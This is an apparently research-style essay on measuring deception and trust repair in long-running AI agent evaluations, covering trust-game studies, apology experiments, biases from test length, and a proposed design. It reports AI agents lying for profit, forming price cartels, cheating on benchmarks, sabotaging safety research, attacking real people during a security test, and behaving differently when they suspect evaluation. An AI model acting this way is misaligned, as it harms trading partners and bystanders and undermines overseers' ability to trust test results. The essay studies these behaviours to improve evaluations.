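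Instructions probably explain some of the lying in Vending-Bench. BusinessDay reported that Andon Labs told Opus 4.6 to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance, which an agent could read as permission to deceive. In Erlei and Meub's repair market, one sentence about fairness nearly eliminated under-treatment. But a profit goal can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra had one too and never lied. Rerunning the year with an instruction to be honest, or with a modest earnings target, would show how much the goal contributes to deception in the models that do lie.

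Andon Labs concludes that the amount of contact between agents explains only part of the difference in collusion between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but it also tried to coordinate prices in a share of its emails more than twice as high as Opus 4.8's.

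Most of the deception that long tasks have revealed so far seems to come from greater opportunity. Long tasks produce failed steps, missing data and price negotiations, which give an agent reasons to deceive that many short tests leave out. A longer task also gives the agent more chances to lie, and pressure can make deception more likely on each occasion, as it did for DeepSeek V3.1. None of these studies shows that an agent becomes less honest simply because it has been working for longer, and in Shi and colleagues' ten-round games, broken promises mostly became less common.

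Length itself may still matter in a few situations, such as when an agent covers up its own earlier mistake, denies something it did months before, or learns that misconduct has no consequences. Most of the evidence for these situations comes from individual transcripts, which can show that such deception happens but not how often.

Researchers could find out how much the history matters by copying situations from long runs into short tests. For example, they could give a fresh agent the supplier's price and the refused discount from day 6 and ask it to write to the new supplier. If it lied as often as agents that had run the business themselves, a short test would be enough to catch that kind of lie. Repeating this with the accounts from day 200 would show whether months of trading had made the agent less honest.

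## Can trust be rebuilt after a lie, and how long does it take to see?

A one-shot test copied from a long run can show whether an agent lies, but it ends before the partner can react, so it can't show how the lie affects the partner or whether trust returns. Seeing whether trust returns takes three phases: the partner comes to rely on the agent, the agent lets it down, and the agent then behaves well while the partner decides whether to rely on it again.

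How quickly trust returns also affects whether lying is profitable. The earlier condition for an honest laptop seller assumed that the shop never trusts a liar again, but the shop might instead return after skipping a few orders. Each order is worth 1 to the seller, a lie gains 3, and the chance of another order is always 0.9. If the shop stays away for three orders, the seller loses 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44, which is less than the gain from lying, so the seller profits by lying each time the shop comes back. A fourth skipped order raises the loss to 3.10, which makes honesty more profitable.

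### What a lie adds to a betrayal

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) compared people whose partner had betrayed them with people whose partner had both betrayed and lied to them. In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The experimenters secretly scripted the partner to return nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in rounds 3 to 7.

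Half of the 262 participants received false promises before the first two rounds, beginning with "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you." The others received no message. Before round 3, the partner sent a promise to always return $9, an apology, both or neither. The table shows how these messages changed the share of people who passed the money, in percentage points. The figures come from a curve the researchers fitted to people's choices.

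| Message | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in rounds 1 and 2, nothing later | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |
| Promise, no earlier lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Promise after lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 | +8 |
| Apology, no earlier lies | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |

In round 3, the lies seemed to have done no extra damage. A difference appeared only as the partner kept behaving well, because people who had not heard any lies regained their trust much faster. A test with a single round after the betrayal would have missed this effect.

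If the partner had not lied before, a promise restored trust quickly, but after a few good rounds, good behavior alone had restored as much trust. After lies, a promise did little at first. The apology had no clear effect, with or without earlier lies. It expressed regret but offered no repayment, explanation or commitment about the future, so a fuller apology might have worked better. In a later trust game, *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust* (Tomlinson, 2012) found that the effects of apologies and promises depended on each other.

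Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust never fully recovers after deception. Their estimates imply that in the long run 89% of people would pass the money to a partner that had only been selfish, and 52% to one that had also lied. But they extrapolated "never" from a handful of rounds in which the partner behaved well, and the 37-point gap has a standard error of 17 points. The lies led more people to pass the money early on, about 71% compared with 45%, so more of them lost it. Some of the lasting distrust could come from that loss rather than from the lie.

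Other features of the design made repair easier than usual. Participants learned what the partner would have returned even when they kept their money, whereas a shop that has stopped buying can't see whether the seller has improved. The betrayal also came in the first two rounds, before the partner had earned any trust. A lie after a year of good service might do more damage, or the good record might limit the damage.

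Whether a lie is profitable can depend on how long the relationship lasts. On average across the different later messages, a lying partner would have earned about $7 more than a silent one over the first two rounds, but about $10 less over the next four.

### Measuring trust by what an agent pays

What an AI partner says can be poor evidence of whether it trusts again. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, adjusted the internal state of a small Qwen model to make it more forgiving. Its answers sounded more forgiving, but it made less forgiving choices in a trust game with a past betrayal. It talked about rebuilding confidence but sent only about $30 of $100. The trust scores in *LH-Deception* have a different weakness, because the supervisor was following instructions about when to lower them.

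Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by how often an agent pays to check a teammate's work. Four agents each know the answer to a different puzzle, and the team escapes only if one of them submits all four answers. To check a teammate's answer, an agent can spend one of its four coins to see that teammate's puzzle and solve it independently. The game eliminates any agent that submits a wrong answer, but if nobody submits anything in a round, it eliminates an agent at random. Each agent that escapes scores the number of coins it has left.

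Three of the agents run on the model under test, while the fourth, D, follows a script that sets when it is right. Because some models check more than others by default, Chen compares each model with a version of itself that has no memory of earlier games. Trust is measured by how far checking falls below this baseline. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only |
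|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable teammate, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini cut its checking by less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed how much it checked. Flash's caution didn't protect its agents. In the games where D sometimes failed, 99% of their deaths happened because nobody submitted an answer.

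After D made one error in the first game, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as often as if it had no memory, even though D was right in the next ten games. Opus and GPT-5.1 regained part of their trust in D. Chen reports that models checked less as the later games went on, but most didn't return to the level they reached within a few games when D was reliable from the start. Sonnet was an exception, checking equally often on average with and without the early error.

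The timing of errors mattered as well as their number. When D was wrong in games 1 and 2, 57% of Sonnet's checks were on D's puzzle, compared with 24% when D was wrong in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen suggests that agents remember earlier games as a short story, and that two errors in a row make a clearer story of an unreliable teammate than two errors separated by good games.

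The evidence for this is limited. The total number of checks was almost the same under both schedules, so the adjacent errors changed which puzzles the two Claude models checked, not how often they checked. When the adjacent errors came in games 4 and 5, only 27% of Opus's checks were on D's puzzle, a smaller share than with the spread errors. That average includes the three games before D's first error, which would lower it. Chen also ran each schedule only ten times per model.

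D makes mistakes but never lies, and the other agents have to infer its mistakes from conflicting answers or from the death of an agent that submitted a wrong answer. The experiment therefore shows how agents treat an unreliable teammate. It is still unknown whether they would treat a liar more harshly, as people did in the experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues.

### From permanent retaliation to newer models

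An early result suggested that AI agents might never cooperate again after a partner defects. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. If its partner defected once and then cooperated, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game. When the prompt said that the other player might make mistakes, GPT-4 began cooperating again in round 3, so its response depended partly on how it interpreted the defection.

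Newer models vary widely in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026) tested 25 of them in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated in the previous round, and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. Gemini 3 models also almost never cooperated straight after a defection. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round, so a defection could hardly reduce its cooperation further.

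These rates can't show whether a model would eventually forgive a defection, because tit for tat would score zero after one, just like a player that never forgives. Telling the two apart requires a partner that defects once and then cooperates for several rounds, as in GPT-4's game. Yao and colleagues ran a similar test with Gemini Pro agents, which retaliated after a forced betrayal in round 6 and cooperated again in round 7, when the opponent made a concession.

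How long a betrayal affects cooperation may also depend on how many past rounds agents can see. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models in games of up to 500 rounds against copies of themselves, and varied how many past rounds they could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, agents cooperated less when they could see more of the past. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 21% when it saw 80.

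The researchers then kept the prompt equally long but replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation. This restored much of the lost cooperation, so the decline came largely from what the record contained. If an agent sees only the last two rounds, a betrayal drops out of view after two good ones, but an agent that sees 80 may keep reacting to it for much longer. In 10 of the 28 combinations, however, agents cooperated at least 95% of the time whatever they could see.

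### Who apologises, and what happens next

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied how AI offenders try to repair trust. They told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, then read the other's message and chose its next move.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they defected, and rarely otherwise. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes apologised even after both sides cooperated. Mistral Large 3 nearly always apologised even when its partner had exploited it. The table shows how often each side cooperated after one agent exploited the other and apologised.

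| Model | Apologising agent | Its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

After apologising, GPT-5.5 and Gemini reliably cooperated next, yet Gemini's partners defected more than half the time, withholding trust from an offender that had changed its conduct. Mistral's apologies were a much less reliable sign of cooperation. After both sides had defected, Mistral cooperated 49% of the time when it apologised and 94% when it didn't.

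Claude cooperated 73% of the time when it apologised for exploiting its partner and 41% when it didn't. Claude chose when to apologise and may have done so when it already intended to cooperate, so the difference doesn't show that apologising made it more cooperative.

Some of the apparent insincerity was probably confusion. The experiment called defection "Option A", and Claude sometimes proposed that both agents cooperate by choosing Option A. When it then chose Option A, it did what it had said it would do, although the result was mutual defection. A researcher who compared only the word "cooperate" with the next move would count this as a broken promise.

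In a second experiment, an apologising agent could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. After exploiting its partner, GPT-5.5 did this in 29 of 30 cases and Gemini in 8 of 30, and both agents cooperated in all of those cases. In the other 22 cases, Gemini apologised without taking any points. It cooperated every time, but its partner did so in only four. This suggests that taking points helped convince Gemini's partners, but Gemini chose when to do it, so those cases may have differed in other ways.

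Payment didn't work for every model. Mistral paid in all 30 cases, but its partner cooperated only once. Claude reached mutual cooperation in 3 of the 14 cases where it paid and in 9 of the 16 where it apologised without paying.

These results are about apologies for defecting, not for lying. The agents hadn't defected themselves, because the researchers supplied the previous round. Each case ended after one further move, so an agent that apologised, cooperated once and then went back to defecting would look the same as one that kept cooperating.

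### How many good rounds does it take?

An offender that has changed and one that only apologises can send the same message, so their partner can tell them apart only by what they do when they could gain from another betrayal.

Suppose a changed offender always tells the truth, while an unchanged one tells the truth with a fixed probability in each round. The table shows how many truthful rounds in a row the partner must see to be 95% sure that the offender has changed. The reasoning is the same as in the earlier calculation about a clean record.

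| How often an unchanged offender tells the truth | If the partner starts with a 50% belief in change | If the partner starts with a 20% belief |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 rounds | 7 rounds |
| 75% | 11 rounds | 16 rounds |
| 90% | 28 rounds | 42 rounds |

Mistral's 48% cooperation after apologising is close to the rate in the first row, and Claude's 73% is close to the second. If those rates persisted, a partner would need roughly five good rounds to tell an apologising Mistral from an agent that had changed, and about ten for Claude.

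Even a long clean record can't show that an offender has reformed if it is waiting for a particular moment to betray its partner again. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10. An offender that followed this pattern could seem to have changed until its partner could no longer respond. A test of whether trust can be rebuilt therefore needs a later high-stakes round, like the one in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, or a known last round.

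Researchers can learn about a model's average conduct by running many short episodes. One further move was enough to show that Mistral often defects after apologising. But running more episodes can't show whether GPT-5.5's cooperation would last, because that requires more rounds in each episode.

A partner's trust may recover more slowly than the offender's conduct changes. In Chen's experiment, ten good games after an early error were too few for most models to recover fully. *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026) simulates agents that are not based on language models and can choose among partners. They went through 80 ordinary rounds, 40 rounds of betrayal by one partner and 80 rounds of repair. Those that returned to the betrayer took 3.5 to 14.5 rounds on average, depending on the type of agent. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) allows 150 steps for a similar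 recovery, but its designers programmed trust to fall three times as fast as it grows, so that figure is not evidence of how real agents behave.

Researchers could study how trust is repaired after lies that agents choose to tell. In *Building and Rebuilding Trust with Promises and Apologies*, Schniter and Sheremeta (2012) let people make and break promises in a trust game. They then announced an unexpected second game and let the promise-breakers send a message before it began. With AI agents, the second game would need to last long enough to show whether the promise-breaker's behavior had changed.

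Chen's game could separate the effect of the lie from the effect of the error. In every run, D would be reliable for several games and then make the same errors, but in half the runs the other agents would learn that D had known the right answer. If they react as people did, both groups should check D equally often at first. Over the following games, the agents that saw only a mistake should stop checking, while the others continue.

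## How does the length of a test bias its honesty score?

A test needs many rounds to follow a lie and its aftermath, but a longer test isn't always more accurate. An honesty score is usually the share of messages, or of whole episodes, in which the agent did not deceive its partner. Adding rounds can raise or lower that share even if the agent's disposition stays the same.

### More messages give more chances to lie

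Suppose an agent lies in 2% of its messages, at random and regardless of the round. The chance that an episode of m messages contains at least one lie is 1 − 0.98ᵐ, which is 10% for 5 messages, 64% for 50 and 98% for 200. The share of completely honest episodes therefore falls from 90% to 2% as the test gets longer, although the agent hasn't changed.

Differences in test length can reverse a comparison between agents. An agent that lies in 10% of its messages will lie at least once in 41% of 5-message episodes. An agent that lies in only 2% of its messages will lie at least once in 64% of 50-message episodes, so it will look worse even though it lies a fifth as often.

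Counting lies per message removes this bias but can introduce the opposite one. If a test contains one temptation and the agent gives in to it with a single lie, its lie rate is 20% in a 5-message test but 2% in a 50-message test. Padding a test with routine messages improves the score. Counting lies per temptation avoids both problems if the researchers know which messages contain temptations.

The calculation also assumes that lies are spread evenly across episodes. If the agent instead lies in every message of 2% of its episodes and never in the rest, its rate per message is still 2%, but only 2% of episodes contain a lie, whether episodes last 5 messages or 200. Researchers need to report both the rate per message and the rate per episode to distinguish an agent that lies occasionally in many episodes from one that lies constantly in a few.

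### Stopping too early, and stopping when the agent expects it

An agent that betrays its partner only in round 15 gets a perfect score in a 10-round test. In a 15-round test, it scores 93% if researchers average over rounds. That score looks like an occasional lapse, even though the agent betrays its partner in every episode.

A known end has the opposite effect. An agent that lies only in the last round scores 80% in a 5-round test, 90% in a 10-round test and 98% in a 50-round test. If its real interactions have no known end, all three scores understate its honesty, and the 5-round score is the least accurate. Reporting the last round separately removes this bias.

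The round-15 agent waits to betray its partner until something happens in round 15, such as a large order, so only a test that reaches that round can reveal the betrayal. The last-round agent will betray its partner in a test of any length if it knows when the test ends. If researchers announce 15 rounds but stop without warning after 10 to save money, they will miss both betrayals.

### A hidden ending scored as a known one

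Researchers can also misjudge an agent by wrongly assuming it knew something about when a game would end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected such a mistake in their earlier paper. Seven models had played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which they could exchange messages before each choice. The first version of the paper described a random ending with a known maximum of 15 rounds. It compared the models' cooperation with the prediction that players who know which round is last will always defect.

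Every game lasted exactly 15 rounds, but the prompts showed only the current round number, so the models didn't know when the game would end. Backward induction doesn't apply without a known end, so the cooperation that had looked like a departure from theory was compatible with it. The steady cooperation in the last rounds also can't show that these models would keep cooperating if they knew when the game would end.

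The audit also found an apparent decline in cooperation that came from the length of the models' reasoning. Each reply was limited to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), including hidden reasoning. Kimi K2 used up the limit before answering in 78% of its turns, and the software recorded each empty answer as a defection. The first version had attributed "strategic defection timing" to Kimi K2. Recorded cooperation across all models fell to 76%, but among real answers it was 94.5% in the first two rounds and 89.5% in the last five.

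In a bluffing game, the same fault made models look more honest. Each player saw a private number from 1 to 6 and announced a number at least that high. The software turned an empty answer into an announcement of 1, which can never be a bluff. This happened on 99.5% of Kimi K2's turns and 86% of GPT-5-mini's. By the last two rounds, the recorded bluffing rate among players with low numbers was 34%, compared with about 52% when only real answers were counted.

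A test that limits deliberation therefore needs a separate allowance for the answer, and researchers should record missing answers as missing. They should also check that a score of zero lies doesn't come from missing data. The first version reported that two rewordings of the bluffing game eliminated bluffing, but the analysis code had found no data and entered a zero. The actual bluffing rates were about 58% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 66% for GPT-4o mini.

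### When the agent expects no future

A one-shot test includes lies that a lasting relationship would deter. Suppose a strategic laptop seller gains 3 by lying and the shop discovers every lie. The seller will lie about a single order, but tell the truth to keep ten future orders worth 1 each. Its honesty score is 0% in the one-shot test and 100% in the longer one. Both scores are correct, but neither predicts what the seller would do in the other situation.

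The size of this bias is still unknown for language-model agents. In *When Agents Lie*, agents broke fewer promises after the first round, but this could be because they had gained experience rather than because they expected future rounds.

### When the agent suspects a test

If an agent suspects that a one-shot interaction is a test, it may treat it as one round of a longer relationship with its developer, which can retrain the model or restrict its use. Whoever reads the transcript then matters more to the agent than the stranger it is supposedly dealing with.

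In the seller example, even a modest suspicion of being tested could make the agent honest. Suppose a lie still gains it 3, but lying in a test would lead to restrictions that lose it 9. If the agent thinks the chance of a test is above one third, the expected loss exceeds the gain, so it tells the truth even to a buyer it will never meet again. The test then overstates how honest the agent would be with a real stranger. The test can also hide the effect of length, because an agent that thinks its developer is always watching expects a long interaction with the developer in every condition, however many rounds the prompt specifies.

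Current models often consider that they might be in a test. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings of *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published those findings in December.

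A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure that is closer to measuring behavior. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge connected signs of test awareness inside the model to a concrete choice it made. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so nobody can use the 43% to correct a score.

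It isn't obvious which way a test's length biases its honesty score. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, with the correct objective and an incorrect one moving results substantially in opposite directions. These tests covered safe conduct in general, so honesty toward a partner may respond differently. But they suggest that an agent's guess about the purpose of a test matters more than its suspicion that it is being tested. For example, an agent acting as a seller might lie more if it thinks the test measures sales.

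peralice added a line about a benchmark, which reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating, possibly because the line mentioned a purpose. Researchers could add such a line to a random half of their episodes at each length. If it raises honesty in short episodes but not in long ones, part of any difference in honesty between short and long episodes comes from agents suspecting that they are being tested.

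A weaker solution is to read the agents' reasoning and drop the episodes in which they mention a test. The remaining episodes are a selected sample, and an agent may suspect a test without writing it down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

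A lie is still evidence of dishonesty when the agent suspects it is being tested. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By the same logic, a lie in a suspected test is more informative than a truthful answer, because the agent may have told the truth only because it thought it was being watched.

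### What zero lies can prove

If an agent lies in a fraction r of episodes, the chance of seeing no lies in n independent episodes is (1 − r)ⁿ. Researchers who see no lies can rule out, with 95% confidence, any r that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest lying rate they can't rule out is about 3/n. After 100 honest episodes, the agent could still be lying in up to about 3% of episodes, and it takes about 300 honest episodes to lower that limit to 1%.

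The upper limit that a test puts on how often an agent lies holds only for the episode length tested. After 100 honest episodes of 10 rounds each, up to 3% of 10-round episodes might still contain a lie. If the risk is the same in every round, as many as 26% of 100-round episodes might contain one. If the risk rises after round 10, the test sets no limit for longer episodes, because an agent that first lies in round 15 would pass any number of 10-round episodes.

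The upper bound on an agent's lying rate should be based on the number of episodes, because messages in the same episode share a partner, a history and often a plan. An agent that has decided to be honest with a buyer will probably be honest in all 50 messages of an episode, so the last 49 add little evidence. After 20 honest episodes, the 95% upper bound is 14%, meaning the agent might still lie in up to 14% of episodes. Treating the 1,000 messages as independent would wrongly lower the bound to 3/1,000, or 0.3%.

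The data can't show how much the messages depend on each other, because an agent that never lies gives no information about whether its lies would cluster. The cautious choice is to treat each episode as one observation. Pechon-Elkins and Chun similarly resample whole games, rather than single rounds, to estimate their margins of error. Episodes may also depend on each other if the agent carries memories from one to the next.

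Claude Opus 5 has the best clean record described so far, with no deception in 472 judged runs of *AgentDecept*. If the runs are independent, this limits its deception rate to about 0.6% on such errands. But Zhang and colleagues made their 477 pressured errands by modifying 257 source tasks, so some runs share a source task. If the agent always behaves the same way in versions of the same task, there are at most 257 independent observations and the limit is about 1.2%. Both figures assume that the judge missed no deception.

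### In which round does the first lie come?

A better way to look for a change over time is to divide the number of agents that first lie in each round by the number that reached that round without lying. If 10 of 100 agents lie in round 1 and 9 of the remaining 90 first lie in round 2, the rate is 10% in both rounds, even though the total number of agents that have lied rises from 10 to 19. For the agent that first lies in round 15, the rate is zero for 14 rounds and then 100%.

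This rate also handles episodes of different lengths. Suppose 50 of 100 episodes end after round 10 without a lie, and 5 of the other 50 contain a first lie in round 11. Dividing 5 by all 100 episodes gives 5%, but the rate among the 50 that reached round 11 is 10%. The method is reliable only if the reasons episodes stop are unrelated to honesty. In *LH-Deception* they may be related, because detected deception could lengthen a run.

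The rate of first lies, measured among agents that haven't yet lied, can fall even if no agent becomes more honest. Suppose 30% of agents lie half the time and the rest never lie. The rate is 15% in round 1, 9% in round 2 and 5% in round 3, because agents leave the count once they lie, and a growing share of those left are honest. The rate can also miss agents that do become more honest, since an agent that lies in round 1 and then stops isn't counted in later rounds. Researchers therefore also need the share of all agents that lie in each round. To find out whether time itself changes an agent's behavior, they have to randomize when the agent faces a temptation to lie.

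### A design that isolates length

The central idea is to put the same temptation in round 2, 10 or 50. The agent sells laptops to a repair shop. In every other round, the batteries are sound and it has nothing to gain by lying. In the chosen round, its diagnostic shows a failing battery, the shop asks about the battery, and a lie would gain the agent 3. Researchers would vary four things at random:

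- The round of the temptation: 2, 10 or 50.
- The ending: this order is the last, exactly ten more will follow, or another will follow each order with probability 10/11, which makes ten more on average.
- The deliberation budget: small or large.
- Cross-episode memory: none, or notes on earlier partners.

Both sides should learn about the ending just before the tempting order. Until then, they know only that another order will follow. If every episode lasted 60 rounds, a temptation in round 2 would leave 58 more orders and one in round 50 would leave 10, so the test could not separate the effect of a long past from that of a short future. A game that really ended at random with these odds would reach round 50 less than 1% of the time. Announcing the ending late avoids both problems, but the agent can't plan around the end from the start. A test for betrayal planned over many rounds would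 have to announce the ending in round 1.

The stakes must be the same in every condition, so each later order is worth 1, the shop is always equally likely to discover a lie, and the prompt doesn't show accumulated earnings, which would be larger by round 50. The shop follows a script so that differences between rounds can't come from the shop becoming more suspicious.

The same judge should score every reply made under temptation, without knowing its round or condition. The judge needs the diagnostic result to check the reply against. For example, peralice at first took some flagged cases of cheating by Fable 5.2 for grader errors, because the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. For this comparison, the judge should not read the rest of the episode. A longer text might produce more accusations, as in Xu and colleagues' audits of whole records, and text length should not make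 an accusation more likely in one condition than in another.

Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues pair each pressured task with a version without pressure. Researchers could likewise pair a tempted round with a similar one in which the battery is sound. False statements in the second round would reveal carelessness or judging errors. Zhang and colleagues also take three votes from the judge and separate undecided cases from honest ones. If undecided cases become more common in later rounds, researchers should calculate the lie rate twice, counting them all first as honest and then as lies.

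### Reading the results

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how often an imaginary agent lied about the failing battery in 200 separate episodes per cell. The agent has a large deliberation budget and no memory of earlier partners.

| Temptation in round | This order is the last | Exactly ten more | Ten more on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 9% | 8% |
| 10 | 30% | 10% | 8% |
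| 50 | 39% | 18% | 17% |

Reading across a row shows how expected future orders affect lying. In round 2, the agent lies 31% of the time if there will be no more orders and 9% if there will be ten, so the prospect of more orders deters most of its lies. When the expected number of orders is the same, lying rates show no clear difference between known and uncertain endings. They differ by only 1 or 2 percentage points, and the margin of error is about 6.

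Each column shows how the number of earlier rounds affects lying. Averaged over the three endings, the agent lies 16% of the time in rounds 2 and 10 and 25% of the time in round 50. The margin of error on this 9-point difference is about 5 points. Something about the 49 earlier rounds makes this agent less honest, and a 10-round test would not have detected the change.

A researcher who compared an ordinary one-shot test with a long relationship would see only the top-left and bottom-right cells. Lying falls from 31% to 17% between them because the longer future lowers it by 23 points and the longer past raises it by 9. The researcher would see only the net fall, so length would seem to make the agent more honest. With another agent, the two effects might cancel out, and length would seem not to matter.

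Agents may lie more in round 50 because the prompt is much longer by then and they have lost track of their instructions. Researchers could test this by adding unrelated text of the same length to some round-2 episodes. If agents also lie more in those episodes, the cause is the length of the prompt rather than the relationship.

If all nine cells had been about 8%, the agent might be mostly truthful regardless of length, or it might have suspected a test in every condition. Adding a line about a benchmark to half the episodes would help tell these explanations apart. If the columns differed only with the large deliberation budget, the agent would need time to think before the prospect of future interactions could deter it from lying.

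### Cost and cheaper versions

The full design has 36 combinations with 200 episodes each, for a total of 7,200 episodes and about 197,000 rounds. Pechon-Elkins and Chun paid about $80 for 1,855 games in February 2026. At that price per game, 7,200 episodes would cost about $310, but their models were mostly small and their games lasted 20 rounds at most.

Long episodes take disproportionately more computation because the model has to process the whole history again in every round. A 50-round episode is five times as long as a 10-round one, but the model has to read about 23 times as much text.

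Researchers could run far fewer rounds by continuing saved transcripts. For each combination of budget and memory, they would run 200 histories without temptations up to round 49, saving copies before rounds 2, 10 and 50. They would then continue every copy under each of the three endings and stop after the tempted reply. This would take about 46,000 rounds, less than a quarter of the number needed without saved transcripts. It would also make the comparison between endings more precise, because the same history leads into all three. But the nine replies from one history aren't independent, so the sample size for any margin of error would still be 200.

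If an episode stops there, the promised orders never arrive. An agent without memory can't find this out, but one that keeps notes might learn that announcements about the future are false. Episodes that feed into an agent's memory should therefore run to their announced end.

An even cheaper version would give the agent a history written by the researchers or another model. The agent might notice that the earlier messages aren't in its own style and suspect a test. If the saved history already contains a lie, the test would measure whether the agent keeps lying, not whether it would start, and the two can differ. In tests of whether models sabotage safety research, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview never began sabotage on its own, yet continued it about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6.

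If money were very tight, I would test only rounds 2 and 50, each with the last-order and ten-more endings, using one budget and no memory. Those four combinations are enough to separate the effect of a long past from that of a long future. With saved transcripts, running them would take about 10,600 rounds.
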